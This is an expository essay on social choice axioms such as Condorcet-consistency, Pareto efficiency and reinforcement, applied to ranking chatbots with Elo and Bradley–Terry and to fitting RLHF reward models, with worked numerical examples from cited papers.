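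*The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) gives a short proof. By anonymity, the result depends only on how many judges prefer A, how many prefer B and how many are indifferent. If A and B have equal support, the result must be a tie, by the renaming argument in the previous section.

Now suppose A has one more supporter than B. If one of A's supporters became indifferent, support would be equal and the result would be a tie. If that judge then supported A again, A would win by positive responsiveness. Repeating this step shows that A wins with any larger lead. By neutrality, B wins whenever it has more supporters than A.

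Plain monotonicity would not be enough, because a rule that always declares a tie is anonymous, neutral and monotonic, and so is one that declares a tie unless a model has two thirds of the votes. Arena calls two models tied when their rank spreads overlap. This practice also lacks positive responsiveness, because one more vote usually leaves the tie in place, but it is reasonable if "tied" means that the data cannot separate the models.

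With only two models, the win-rate rule, Copeland's rule, Kemeny's rule and Bradley–Terry all reduce to majority rule. They disagreed in the first section only because of the third model. Sequential Elo does not reduce to majority rule even with two models. This is consistent with May's theorem because Elo is not anonymous.

### Scores that depend on features

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect comparisons of answers, fit a reward model to them, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has to score answers that no judge has seen, so it computes each score from features, which are numbers that describe the answer and usually come from inside a language model. This means it cannot give each answer any score, as a leaderboard can for each model. In the simplest version, the reward is linear,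 meaning that it is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a weight.

The swap argument fails for linear rewards because exchanging the scores of two answers means changing the weights, which changes the scores of other answers as well. Some orders may be impossible. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in increasing or decreasing order of the feature, but not in any of the other four orders.

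The best-fitting linear reward may contradict some judgments even when another linear reward would respect them all. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show this with a single judge. In one version of their example, answer X has features (1, 0), Y has (0, 0) and Z has (−0.1, 0.1). The judge weights the features 0.5 and 1, so X is worth 0.5, Z 0.05 and Y 0, and the judge ranks them X, Z, Y. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the three comparisons, with the weight vector restricted to length 1, gives a vector within about 3 degrees of the first feature's axis. That vector gives Z a reward of −0.09, below Y's 0, although the only judge prefers Z to Y.

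The limit on length forces a trade-off, and the best fit mostly reflects the two comparisons that involve X, because X lies far from the other answers and a change in direction affects those rewards a great deal. Y and Z are so close together that ranking them correctly would improve the fit very little. With one judge and no limit, the weights could grow until all three comparisons came out right. When judges disagree, however, large gaps on the disputed pairs worsen the fit, which keeps the weights small even without an explicit limit.

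### Linear rewards can reverse a unanimous judgment

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen under a broad class of fitting methods. Each method chooses the weights that minimise the total penalty across all judgments, where the penalty for a judgment depends on x, the rejected answer's reward minus the preferred answer's. Theorem 3.1 covers every penalty function that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, provided that some value of x has a lower penalty than x = 0. This includes Bradley–Terry's penalty, ln(1 + e^x). For every such function, there are answers and judges for which the fitted linear reward violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency, the requirement that the ranking follow the majorities when they form an order.

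The construction uses three answers and a near-copy of each. The table gives one instance, with the rewards that Bradley–Terry assigns.

| Answer | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 0.93 |
| P′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.89 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 0.51 |
| Q′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.47 |
| R′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.04 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 |

Two thirds of the judges rank the answers in the order of the table. The other third rank them R′, R, Q′, Q, P′, P. The two groups disagree on 14 of the 15 pairs and agree only that R′ is better than R. The fitted weights are about 0.42 and 0.09. The resulting ranking matches the majority on all 14 disputed pairs but puts R above R′, contrary to the unanimous judgment.

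A linear reward could have avoided this. Weights of 1 and 3 produce exactly the majority's order, which satisfies both axioms. (The published proof gives an incorrect vector at this point, which Nasipuri and colleagues note can be corrected.)

The general proof starts with each copy in the same place as its original. The total loss is then four times the loss for P, Q and R alone, plus a constant, so the best weights are the same as for those three answers. Ge and colleagues choose the size of the majority so that the best weight on the first feature is large enough for a small move in the direction of R′ to lower an answer's score. Finally, they move the copies slightly apart. The best weights change continuously, so for small enough moves R′ still scores below R.

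More data of the same kind would not help, since the theorem already assumes a complete ranking from every judge, with every pair compared equally often. The theorem proves that the fit can reverse a unanimous preference, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also concerns linear rewards on fixed features, whereas developers often train the whole network that produces the features.

### More flexible rewards

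Hollender and Kraiczy tested whether more flexible reward functions solve the problem. They proved that polynomials of any fixed degree can violate both axioms. Three judges are enough to produce a violation, and for polynomials of degree two, eight answers are enough. There are enough answers to determine the best polynomial completely, so it cannot be adjusted to correct the order of one close pair. They also proved that Pareto efficiency can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters are suitably bounded. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

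*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) separates loss caused by features that fail to distinguish answers from loss caused by judgments that no score could fit. For example, if majorities prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward can match all three preferences, however detailed the features are.

### Changing the rule

Ge and colleagues first tried penalising only disagreements with the majority on each pair. This guarantees pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority order, but they proved that a linear rule cannot be Pareto efficient if it uses only the direction of each majority.

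The counterexample has a central answer with features (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and eight outer answers, each with +1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the other three. The central answer beats each outer answer by a majority. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the weights, which is less than the largest absolute weight, and one of the outer answers has a reward equal to that absolute weight. So every linear reward puts some outer answer above the central one. For any outer answer, five judges could produce the same majorities while all preferring the central answer to it.

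The rule therefore needs information about which judgments are unanimous. "Leximax Copeland subject to PO" (Pareto optimality, another name for Pareto efficiency) fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only answers that some linear reward could put there while keeping every unanimous pair in order, and picks the one that beats the most other answers by majority. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies Pareto efficiency and, when a linear reward can produce the majority order, pairwise majority consistency. The rule also puts an answer first if most judges rank it first, and keeps a top answer on top if a judge moves it up.

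These guarantees assume that each judge's whole ranking comes from some linear reward on the same features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption, there may be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous pairs, in which case the rule returns nothing. The rule also requires data on every majority and every unanimous pair, while a typical RLHF dataset has only a few comparisons from each person. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from samples.

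### Changing the data

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fitting method and change the comparisons. If the differences between the compared answers' feature vectors all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, a linear reward fitted with Bradley–Terry or a similar loss is Pareto efficient, even for pairs of answers that are not in the data. This result assumes that the judges' preferences are linear in the features and that at least two judges have different tastes.

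This is because, with such even data and weights of a given length, the loss for each judge depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and the judge's own. If the fit reversed a unanimous preference, tilting the fitted weights toward that preference would bring them closer to every judge's weights and so reduce the loss.

Equal length is easy to arrange by dividing each difference vector by its length before fitting. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. The theorem describes a continuous ideal, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many real comparisons would approximate it closely enough. The fit can violate pairwise majority consistency even in the ideal case. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect, because the axiom would make the reward jump from one group's taste to the other's as the first group's share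 fell from just above half to just below.

They also suggest treating written principles as the judges. A large group of people will rarely all agree on a pair of answers, but unanimity is more likely when, as some developers do, each answer is judged against a few principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A Pareto violation would then mean that the less helpful and more harmful of two answers earned the higher reward.

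### Enforcing the axioms directly

Nasipuri and colleagues write the axioms as constraints in a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. They add an adjustment to each answer's linear reward and minimise the total adjustment needed to put every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order by a fixed margin. If the majority preferences form a cycle, they drop enough majority pairs to break it, but never a unanimous pair. The adjusted rewards satisfy Pareto efficiency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet-consistency, without assumptions about the judges or the choice of comparisons.

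However, the adjustments exist only for answers in the data, so a new answer gets only the linear part of the reward, which can still violate the axioms. A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for falling short of the required margin on any pair. This tends to reduce the number of reversed pairs but make the adjustments larger.

Nasipuri and colleagues compared the methods on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to deliberate on. They sampled 500 questions, each with four statements that five people had ranked, and described each statement by 768 features. The table shows how many pairs the linear part of each reward put in the wrong order.

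| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total adjustment | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| With the added penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Linear Bradley–Terry reversed about one unanimous judgment in 45, so such reversals also occur outside specially constructed examples. However, the comparison favours the linear programs because it counts errors on the same pairs whose order they used as constraints. It does not test whether their rewards would also order new answers better.

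## Following head-to-head majorities (Condorcet-consistency)

A Condorcet winner is a model that beats every other model by a majority in head-to-head comparisons. A set of models can have at most one, since two Condorcet winners would have to beat each other. An evaluation rule is Condorcet-consistent if it puts the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. A rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency if, whenever the majorities on all pairs form an order, it returns exactly that order.

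Unlike monotonicity, these two axioms distinguish between the rules that work from a tally. Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule satisfy both, while the win-rate rule and Bradley–Terry violate both, even on a balanced tally.

### How the two axioms differ

Condorcet-consistency concerns only first place, but it applies to more tallies than pairwise majority consistency does. Suppose A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. A is the Condorcet winner, so it must come first. Pairwise majority consistency requires nothing here, because the majorities among B, C and D form a cycle rather than an order.

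A Condorcet-consistent rule can still violate pairwise majority consistency. Suppose A beats B by 18 to 2 and C by 11 to 9, and B beats C by 11 to 9. The majorities form the order A, B, C, but a rule that puts the Condorcet winner first and sorts the rest by win rate returns A, C, B, because C has 18 wins and B has 13.

Copeland's rule satisfies both axioms. On a list of n models, a Condorcet winner has n − 1 points, and every other model has lost at least once, so it has at most n − 2. If the majorities form an order, the points run n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0 in that order. Kemeny's rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency because a ranking that matches the majority on every pair agrees with the most judgments possible. It is Condorcet-consistent because moving a Condorcet winner up to first place gains more agreements than it loses for each model the winner passes.

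### Majority cycles

Majorities can form a cycle even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three models A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner.

Neither axiom determines the result for such a tally, so a Condorcet-consistent rule needs another principle. Copeland's rule ties the three models, while Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest of the three majorities. In 1958 the economist Duncan Black proposed choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the model with the highest Borda count. In *A Characterization of Black’s Voting Rule*, Barberà and Bossert (2025) give what they believe is the first set of axioms that only this rule satisfies.

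### How often majorities cycle

If judges ranked models at random, cycles would be common. For three judges and three models, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) divides n answers into separate groups of three to get a lower bound of 1 − (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋ on the chance of at least one cycle, where ⌊n/3⌋ is n/3 rounded down. The bound is 44 per cent for 30 answers and over 99 per cent for 300. But real judges agree to some extent about which models are good, which makes cycles rarer. A list that contains a cycle can also still have a Condorcet winner, which beats every model in the cycle.

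Studies of Chatbot Arena votes have tended to find a model at the top that no other model beats:

- *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other model in its selection, although the majorities among all the selected models did not form an order.
- Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, searched 33,000 conversations with 20 models for cycles. They computed a maximal lottery, set aside the models that received any probability, and repeated the procedure on the rest. A model that beats all the remaining ones receives all the probability, so a group of several models points to a cycle or a tie. They found one cycle of three models, low in the ranking.
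- Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied a maximal lottery to later Arena votes. It put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can happen only if no other model had a majority against it.

A model that leads in the pooled votes may not lead in every group of users. Khalaf and colleagues grouped the Arena votes by prompt language. On the five most disputed pairs of models, two language groups drawn at random in proportion to their size had opposite majorities 42 to 47 per cent of the time. The mix of languages can therefore affect whether the pooled majorities form a cycle.

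*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested Arena votes for a broader kind of inconsistency than majority cycles. If Bradley–Terry fits a tally exactly, the log-odds of winning add up to zero around any loop of models. In the first section's table of A, B and C, the log-odds are 0.20 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C and −0.20 for C over A. They add up to 2.20, even though the majorities form an order. In 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, Xing found loop sums larger than chance would explain (p = 0.008). This is evidence against an exact Bradley–Terry fit, but it does not measure how many majorities cycle.

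*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reported much higher figures, with at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, the general knowledge test, but its voters were metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length. Fast models are often less accurate, so such metrics conflict more systematically than people do. The paper also counted a subject if any set of three metrics produced a cycle. For human judgments, the share of all triples of models that cycle remains poorly measured.

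### How Bradley–Terry passes over a Condorcet winner

In the first section's table, head-to-head majorities rank the models A, B, C, but the win-rate rule and Bradley–Terry both rank them B, A, C, even though every pair was compared equally often.

Noothigattu and colleagues give a smaller example, in which A beats B and C by 3 to 2 each and B beats C by 10 to 1. The Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.316 for B and −1.256 for C. If B had beaten C by only 4 to 1, every pair would have met five times and A and B would have six wins each, so their scores would be equal. Each additional win over C raises B's score further above A's, although the results between A and B stay the same.

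Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood scores still violate pairwise majority consistency when the logistic curve is replaced with any other strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable curve, such as the one in the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

### One random tally in six

Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how often violations occur by sampling random tallies of three models. They fixed the majority order as A, B, C and drew each of the three winning shares uniformly between 50 and 100 per cent. Bradley–Terry's ranking differed from the majority order in 16.6 per cent of tallies, and Thurstone–Mosteller's in 17.8 per cent.

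For Bradley–Terry on balanced tallies, the exact figure is 1/6. Let u be A's margin over B, v be A's margin over C, and w be B's margin over C, each divided by the number of comparisons, so that 11 to 9 is a margin of 0.1. Drawing the winning shares evenly between 50 and 100 per cent means drawing the margins evenly between 0 and 1. On a balanced tally, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins, and therefore also by total margin:

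- A has u + v,
- B has w − u,
- C has −v − w.

C can never overtake A, so the ranking can go wrong in two ways. B overtakes A if w − u > u + v, which simplifies to 2u + v < w. C overtakes B if −v − w > w − u, which simplifies to 2w + v < u. These cannot both happen, because adding the two inequalities gives u + 2v + w < 0, which is impossible.

For a fixed w, the values of u and v that satisfy 2u + v < w fill a right-angled triangle with sides w/2 and w, whose area is w²/4. Adding up these areas as w runs from 0 to 1 gives

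∫ w²/4 dw = 1/12.

Exchanging u and w gives the same volume for the other inequality, so the total is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

The Condorcet winner loses first place only when B overtakes A. Bradley–Terry therefore violates Condorcet-consistency on one in 12 random tallies. On another one in 12, it keeps the winner first but puts the second and third models in the wrong order.

Real tallies are not random draws of this kind. Shrinking all the margins by the same factor, as in a closer race, would not change the rate, because the inequalities depend only on the ratios between margins. But neither inequality can hold if A's margin over C is at least as large as each of the other two margins. We would expect such margins if all the models lay on a single scale of strength, with C furthest from A. Arena votes do not always fit this pattern. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*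 lists cases from its Arena data that violate stronger transitivity conditions.

In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, three agents compete in a pentathlon, and each of the five events acts as a judge that ranks them. C beats A by 3 to 2 and B by 3 to 2, and A beats B by 4 to 1. C is the Condorcet winner, but a fitted Elo model, which is Bradley–Terry on Elo's scale, gives A and C the same rating because each has six wins. In the notation above, with A as the runner-up, 2u + v and w both equal 0.6, so the example lies exactly on the boundary. If A had beaten B in all five events, Elo would have rated A above C, even though C beats A head-to-head.

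Whether the tie breaks the axiom depends on the definition. Noothigattu and colleagues require only that, when the majorities form an order, a model never rank below one it beats, which allows the tie. Barberà and Bossert state Condorcet's own principle as requiring that the Condorcet winner alone be chosen, which rules out a tie for first place.

### The argument for following majorities

The case for Condorcet-consistency has three premises.

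1. Between two models, the one that more judges prefer should rank higher.
2. If judges' opinions of two models stay the same, the presence of other models on the list gives no reason to reverse their order.
3. The Condorcet winner has a majority against each of the other models.

The Condorcet winner should therefore rank above every other model. If a company that must serve one model to everyone chose B from the first section's table, 11 of the 20 judgments between A and B would favour replacing it with A. No other model has a majority over A.

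May's theorem supports the first premise, although it assumes that each judgment records which option is better but not by how much. The third premise is a fact about the tally, but it is uncertain when a majority is as narrow as 11 to 9.

The second premise is the most disputed. The first two premises contradict each other whenever majorities form a cycle, so nobody can apply both to every tally. Defenders of the axiom apply them only where the majorities do not conflict over first place. According to Barberà and Bossert, many authors from Condorcet's time to the present would accept the Condorcet winner when one exists, and disagree mainly about what to do when there is none.

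### Borda's objection

Borda thought that a Condorcet winner could be the wrong choice. In his view, a model should be judged by its total support across all its comparisons, which depends on how decisive each win is. In the first section's table, people prefer B's answer to a randomly chosen rival's 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for A's.

Barberà and Bossert break the Borda comparison of two models into two parts: the number of judges who prefer each model, and the number of models that judges place between them. One of the groups that produced the table in the first section had eleven judges who ranked the models A > B > C, seven who ranked them B > C > A and two who ranked them C > B > A. A leads B by two judges. But seven judges place C between B and A, and nobody places C between A and B, so B gains seven points and finishes five ahead. Borda's rule treats these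 seven judges as preferring B to A more strongly than the eleven prefer A to B. If no judge placed another model between the two, Borda and Condorcet would agree about them.

Noothigattu and colleagues also describe their counterexample as a trade-off rather than a pathology. The scores reflect a strong preference on one pair and, as a result, override a weak majority on another.

The objection applies most to Copeland's rule, because Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries account for the size of each win. But even these two methods never choose a rival over the Condorcet winner, however large the rival's win over a third model.

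### What a large majority measures

Defenders of the axiom can reply that an 18 to 2 majority measures how many judges agree, which may differ from how much better one answer is. B may beat C 18 to 2 when their answers are identical except for a small formatting error in C's that everyone notices. A may beat B by only 11 to 9, even with much more accurate answers, if few judges check the facts.

Xing develops this idea into a model of judges with limited attention. The log odds that a judge picks one answer equal the true difference in quality multiplied by the attention the judge gives the comparison, plus a bias towards one answer. One of Xing's examples has no bias and true qualities of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

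| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Share for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

The majority favours the better answer in every pair, and A is the Condorcet winner. But Bradley–Terry ranks B first, because judges notice C's faults more easily when they see C beside B. More votes would not correct the ranking, since the shares in the table are already exact.

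The reply is weaker if judges are biased as well as inattentive, because a preference for long or confident answers can reverse a majority, and following majorities then gives the wrong order too. Xing also proves that an analyst cannot separate quality, attention and bias using votes alone, because different combinations of the three produce the same votes. Choosing between Borda and Condorcet therefore requires other evidence about what judges notice, such as expert checks of a sample of answers. Borda's reasoning is more convincing than the reply where large majorities reflect large differences in quality, but less convincing where they mostly reflect differences that are easy to see.

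The seven judges add to B's lead only because C is on the list, which is a separate problem for Borda. A later section covers this dependence on other models.

### When reward learning follows majorities

Reward models in RLHF can satisfy both majority axioms, even though they usually rely on Bradley–Terry. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that they do if labellers compare every pair of answers to a prompt and exactly one labeller judges each pair. Different labellers may judge different pairs, and the judgments may form cycles. The theorem also assumes that a reward model can give each answer any score, unlike the linear reward models of the previous section.

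The result follows from the equivalence between Bradley–Terry and the win-rate rule. If every pair has exactly one judgment, the tally is balanced, so Bradley–Terry ranks answers by total wins. Each win is also a head-to-head majority, so an answer's total wins equal the number of opponents it beats, which is its Copeland score.

The same reasoning applies when several labellers judge each pair, provided that developers first replace each pair's judgments with a single label for the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues call this method Copeland RLHF. In the first section's table, it turns majorities of 11 to 9, 11 to 9 and 18 to 2 into three wins of 1 to 0, which changes the order from B, A, C to A, B, C. If every labeller has a complete ranking, the method also satisfies Pareto efficiency.

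There is a gap in the proof. It assumes that the best-fitting scores are finite, but with one label per pair, a Condorcet winner has never lost, so its score would grow without bound. A small penalty on large scores closes the gap. If the analyst subtracts (λ/2) × s(i)² for each answer from the logarithm of the probability, the condition from the first section becomes

W(i) + 1/2 = f(s(i)) + λ × s(i).

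The right-hand side is still the same strictly increasing function for every answer, so the scores are finite and follow the number of wins.

### Are the conditions plausible?

The condition that only one labeller judges each pair is realistic because a second opinion on every comparison would double the cost. Xiao and colleagues support the condition that labellers compare every pair by citing OpenAI's 2022 account of its training method, in which labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers supplies all 36 comparisons. Other datasets contain only two answers per prompt, so they satisfy this second condition trivially.

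But under these conditions, the "majority" on each pair is one person. If the same labeller ranks all the answers, a reward model satisfies pairwise majority consistency by reproducing that labeller's ranking, whether or not most of the people whose preferences the developer wants to learn would agree with it.

Suppose a developer draws one judgment at random for each pair in the first section's table. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent, and B with probability 0.45 × 0.9, or 40.5 per cent. C wins both in 4.5 per cent of cases, and the three labels form a cycle in the remaining 25 per cent or so. The reward model satisfies Condorcet-consistency on the labels every time, but it puts B first more often than A, the Condorcet winner among all the judges.

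Majority-vote labels solve this problem only if there are enough labellers. With independent judgments and an odd number of labellers per pair, at least nine are needed for A to be more likely than B to win both its comparisons. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many more labellers and much more data.

A trained reward model also departs from the theorem because it scores all answers with shared parameters, learned from many prompts at once. Different people's judgments of similar answers therefore affect the same parameters. This resembles having several labellers for one pair, where Bradley–Terry follows average win rates and can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

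Xiao and colleagues use their theorem to explain why RLHF works well in practice, but they also call RLHF's agreement with the axioms "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels. The second description is better supported, because a reward model that reproduced one careless labeller's rankings would satisfy both axioms just as well.

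## Agreement between groups of judges (reinforcement)

Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups of judges agree on a result, pooling their judgments preserves it. If English speakers and Spanish speakers both rank model A above model B, the combined ranking should also place A above B. The win-rate rule satisfies this axiom on balanced tallies, and it is the only rule that also satisfies three further axioms described below. Bradley–Terry also satisfies reinforcement on balanced tallies but can violate it when some pairs have more comparisons than others.

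### Names and versions

Merlin notes that Young called this axiom consistency, Smith called it separability, and Moulin and Myerson called it reinforcement. Khalaf and colleagues call it population consistency. It relates the results on three tallies, one for each of two groups and one for the pool, so it differs from Condorcet-consistency and pairwise majority consistency, which concern the result on a single tally.

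It also comes in three versions, depending on what the groups agree about.

- **Winners.** If at least one model comes first in both groups, the winners in the pool are exactly the models that come first in both.
- **Whole ranking.** If both groups produce the same ranking, so does the pool.
- **One pair.** If both groups rank A at least as high as B, so does the pool, and if either group ranks A strictly higher, so does the pool.

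For a rule that returns a single ranking, possibly with ties, the one-pair version implies the other two. Two groups with the same ranking agree on every pair, so the pool must have that ranking too. If A comes first in both groups, it ranks at least as high as every other model in both, and therefore in the pool.

The whole-ranking version is much weaker. Kemeny's rule satisfies it, because the number of judgments in the pool that agree with a ranking is the sum of the numbers in the two groups. Young and Levenglick's characterization of Kemeny's rule, which the next section covers, relies on this version. But Kemeny's rule violates the winners version, as Lederer (2024) points out in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*. The following example has 20 judges in each group.

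| | A against B | A against C | B against C | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 11–9 | 11–9 | 15–5 | A, B, C |
| Group 2 | 8–12 | 14–6 | 6–14 | A, C, B |
| Pooled | 19–21 | 25–15 | 21–19 | B, A, C |

Both groups put A first, but the pool puts B first. The whole-ranking version allows this because the groups disagree about B and C.

### Reinforcement and scoring rules

When every judge ranks all the models, the only anonymous and neutral rules that satisfy the one-pair version of reinforcement are scoring rules, possibly with further scoring rules to break ties. Smith proved this in 1973, and Young proved the corresponding result for the winners version in 1975. A scoring rule gives a model a fixed number of points for each place in a judge's ranking and adds up the points. Examples include the Borda count and plurality, which gives one point for first place and none for any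 other.

The proof that Merlin presents is geometric. Anonymity means that only the number of judges with each ranking matters, so a group of judges can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each possible ranking. Reinforcement means that adding two points at which A is ahead of B gives another such point, and the same holds for points at which B is ahead. The two sets are therefore convex, and a flat boundary separates them, so each judge's ranking adds a fixed amount to A's lead over B. Neutrality means that this amount depends only on the places the judge gives the two models, so it is the difference between the scores for those places.

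An extra condition rules out the tie-breaking rules. Chebotarev and Shamis (2006), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, call one form of it overwhelming majority. It requires that if one group has a single winner, that winner still wins when any other group is combined with enough copies of the first. The axioms so far don't require points to fall from first place to last, so a rule that gives the most points to last place also satisfies reinforcement. Another axiom, such as Pareto efficiency or monotonicity, is needed to exclude it.

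Of these scoring rules, only the Borda count can be computed from a tally. For example, the two populations of 20 judges in the first section produce the same tally but give C different plurality scores.

Young proved in 1974 that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, the winners version of reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires that a lone judge's favourite wins. Cancellation requires all the models to tie if the judges split evenly on every pair.

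### Deriving the win-rate rule

Young's theorem assumes that each judge has a consistent ranking, which is a strong assumption about people comparing chatbots. *A further characterization of Borda ranking method* (Nitzan and Rubinstein, 1981) drops it. There, each judge compares every pair once, without ties, and may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A "judge" can therefore also be a round of votes by different people, with one vote on each pair. Any balanced tally without ties can be divided into such rounds.

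Ranking models by total wins is provably the only method that satisfies a particular set of four axioms. On a balanced tally, this method is the win-rate rule.

1. Neutrality.
2. Monotonicity, in a strict form. If A ranks at least as high as B, and one judge switches from preferring some third model to A to preferring A to it, then A ranks strictly above B.
3. Reinforcement, in the one-pair version.
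4. Cancellation.

None of the four axioms is redundant. Without neutrality, a rule could multiply each model's total margin by a number that depends on the model's name. Without monotonicity, it could rank models by total losses. Without reinforcement, it could be Copeland's rule with total wins as the tie-breaker. Without cancellation, it could square the number of wins each judge gives a model and then add up the squares. Anonymity follows from these four axioms, so it is not listed separately.

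The proof first shows that only the margins matter. Pooling any set of judgments with a copy in which every judgment is reversed splits every pair evenly, so by cancellation all the models tie. If A is ahead of B in the original set, B must be ahead of A in the reversed set, because otherwise reinforcement would put A ahead in the pooled set.

Suppose two sets of judgments have the same margins, but A is ahead of B in the first and not in the second. Then A ranks at least as high as B when the second set is reversed. By reinforcement, A is ahead when the first set is pooled with the reversed second set. But every pair in this pool splits evenly, so cancellation requires a tie, which is a contradiction. Sets with the same margins must therefore give the same ranking.

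To finish the proof, Nitzan and Rubinstein redistribute the judgments among the judges, without changing the tally, so that the model with more total wins has at least as many wins as its rival from every judge. This is not always possible, although they describe it as easy. In the first section's table, B has 27 wins and A has 22. A judge who prefers A to B has given A a win, so B can match A only if that judge also prefers B to C and C to A. Eleven judges prefer A to B, but only nine prefer C to A, so B cannot match A for every judge.

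The theorem is still true, and splitting the table's margins into three parts closes the gap.

| | A over B | A over C | B over C | Order of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal leads over C | 0 | 9 | 9 | tie |
| A cycle | 7 | −7 | 7 | tie |
| Remainder | −5 | 0 | 0 | B ahead |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 16 | B ahead |

(Doubling every figure turns each row into a possible balanced tally and, by reinforcement, doesn't change the order.) Swapping the names A and B leaves the first row unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. The second row is an even cycle, which any neutral rule must treat as a three-way tie, as explained earlier.

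In the third row, B leads A directly and everything else is even. Adding another cycle cannot affect the order of A and B, but it replaces this lead with a lead of B over C and a lead of C over A. Compared with an even tally, B now has more wins over C and A has fewer, so B is ahead by monotonicity. By reinforcement, B is also ahead in the sum.

The remainder is 5, the difference between 27 and 22 wins. The same split works for any balanced tally with at least three models, and the remainder is always the difference in total wins. Since Bradley–Terry gives the same order as the win-rate rule on balanced tallies, the theorem also supports the Bradley–Terry order on those tallies.

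### Should an evaluator accept cancellation?

Suppose ten judges rank three models A > B > C and ten rank them C > B > A. Every pair splits 10 to 10, so cancellation requires a three-way tie. This rules out ranking B first because it is nobody's last choice, which someone choosing a single model for everybody might prefer. It also rules out ranking A or C above B, which someone who wants as many people as possible to get their favourite might prefer.

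For an arena that has only a tally, the cancellation axiom adds no restriction beyond neutrality. If every pair in a balanced tally splits evenly, renaming the models leaves the tally unchanged, so neutrality already requires a tie. Chebotarev and Shamis list a later theorem by Young that is consistent with this. For balanced paired comparisons, it derives the same winners as the Borda count from neutrality, reinforcement and a weak unanimity condition, without cancellation. Cancellation does restrict an evaluator who has full rankings from each judge, because it discards information about which judges agree with each other.

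Cancellation causes a different problem when comparison counts differ. Together with reinforcement, it makes the ranking depend only on margins, so a record of 60 wins and 40 losses counts the same as one of 25 wins and 5 losses. Few evaluators would want to treat win rates of 60 per cent and 83 per cent as equal evidence of quality, and to avoid doing so they must give up one of the two axioms for such data.

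Bradley–Terry violates reinforcement. It satisfies cancellation, because equal strengths fit evenly split votes best. Suppose A beats C by 60 to 40, B beats C by 25 to 5, and A and B never meet. Bradley–Terry ranks B above A. If A and B swap records, it ranks A above B, although both still beat C by 20 votes. A rule that satisfied both axioms would give the same ranking in both cases.

### How Bradley–Terry violates reinforcement

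Noothigattu and colleagues give a counterexample to the one-pair version. Two groups of judges compare A with C, and each group also compares one other pair. The table also includes the Bradley–Terry scores, with A fixed at zero.

| | A against C | C against B | B against A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6–4 | 100–1 | – | −5.01 | −0.41 |
| Group 2 | 6–4 | – | 100–1 | +4.61 | −0.41 |
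| Pooled | 12–8 | 100–1 | 100–1 | +1.95 | +3.90 |

A scores higher than C in both groups but far lower when the groups are pooled. The pooled scores imply a win rate of about 2 per cent for A against C, although A won 60 per cent of their comparisons.

Within each group, B is compared with only one of the other two models, so the fit can adjust B's score without affecting the order of A and C, which depends only on the ten votes between them. In the pool, the votes form a cycle in which C beats B and B beats A by huge majorities, while A beats C narrowly. The best fit ranks the models C, B, A, which contradicts only A's narrow win over C. Kemeny's rule also overrides that result and gives the same ranking.

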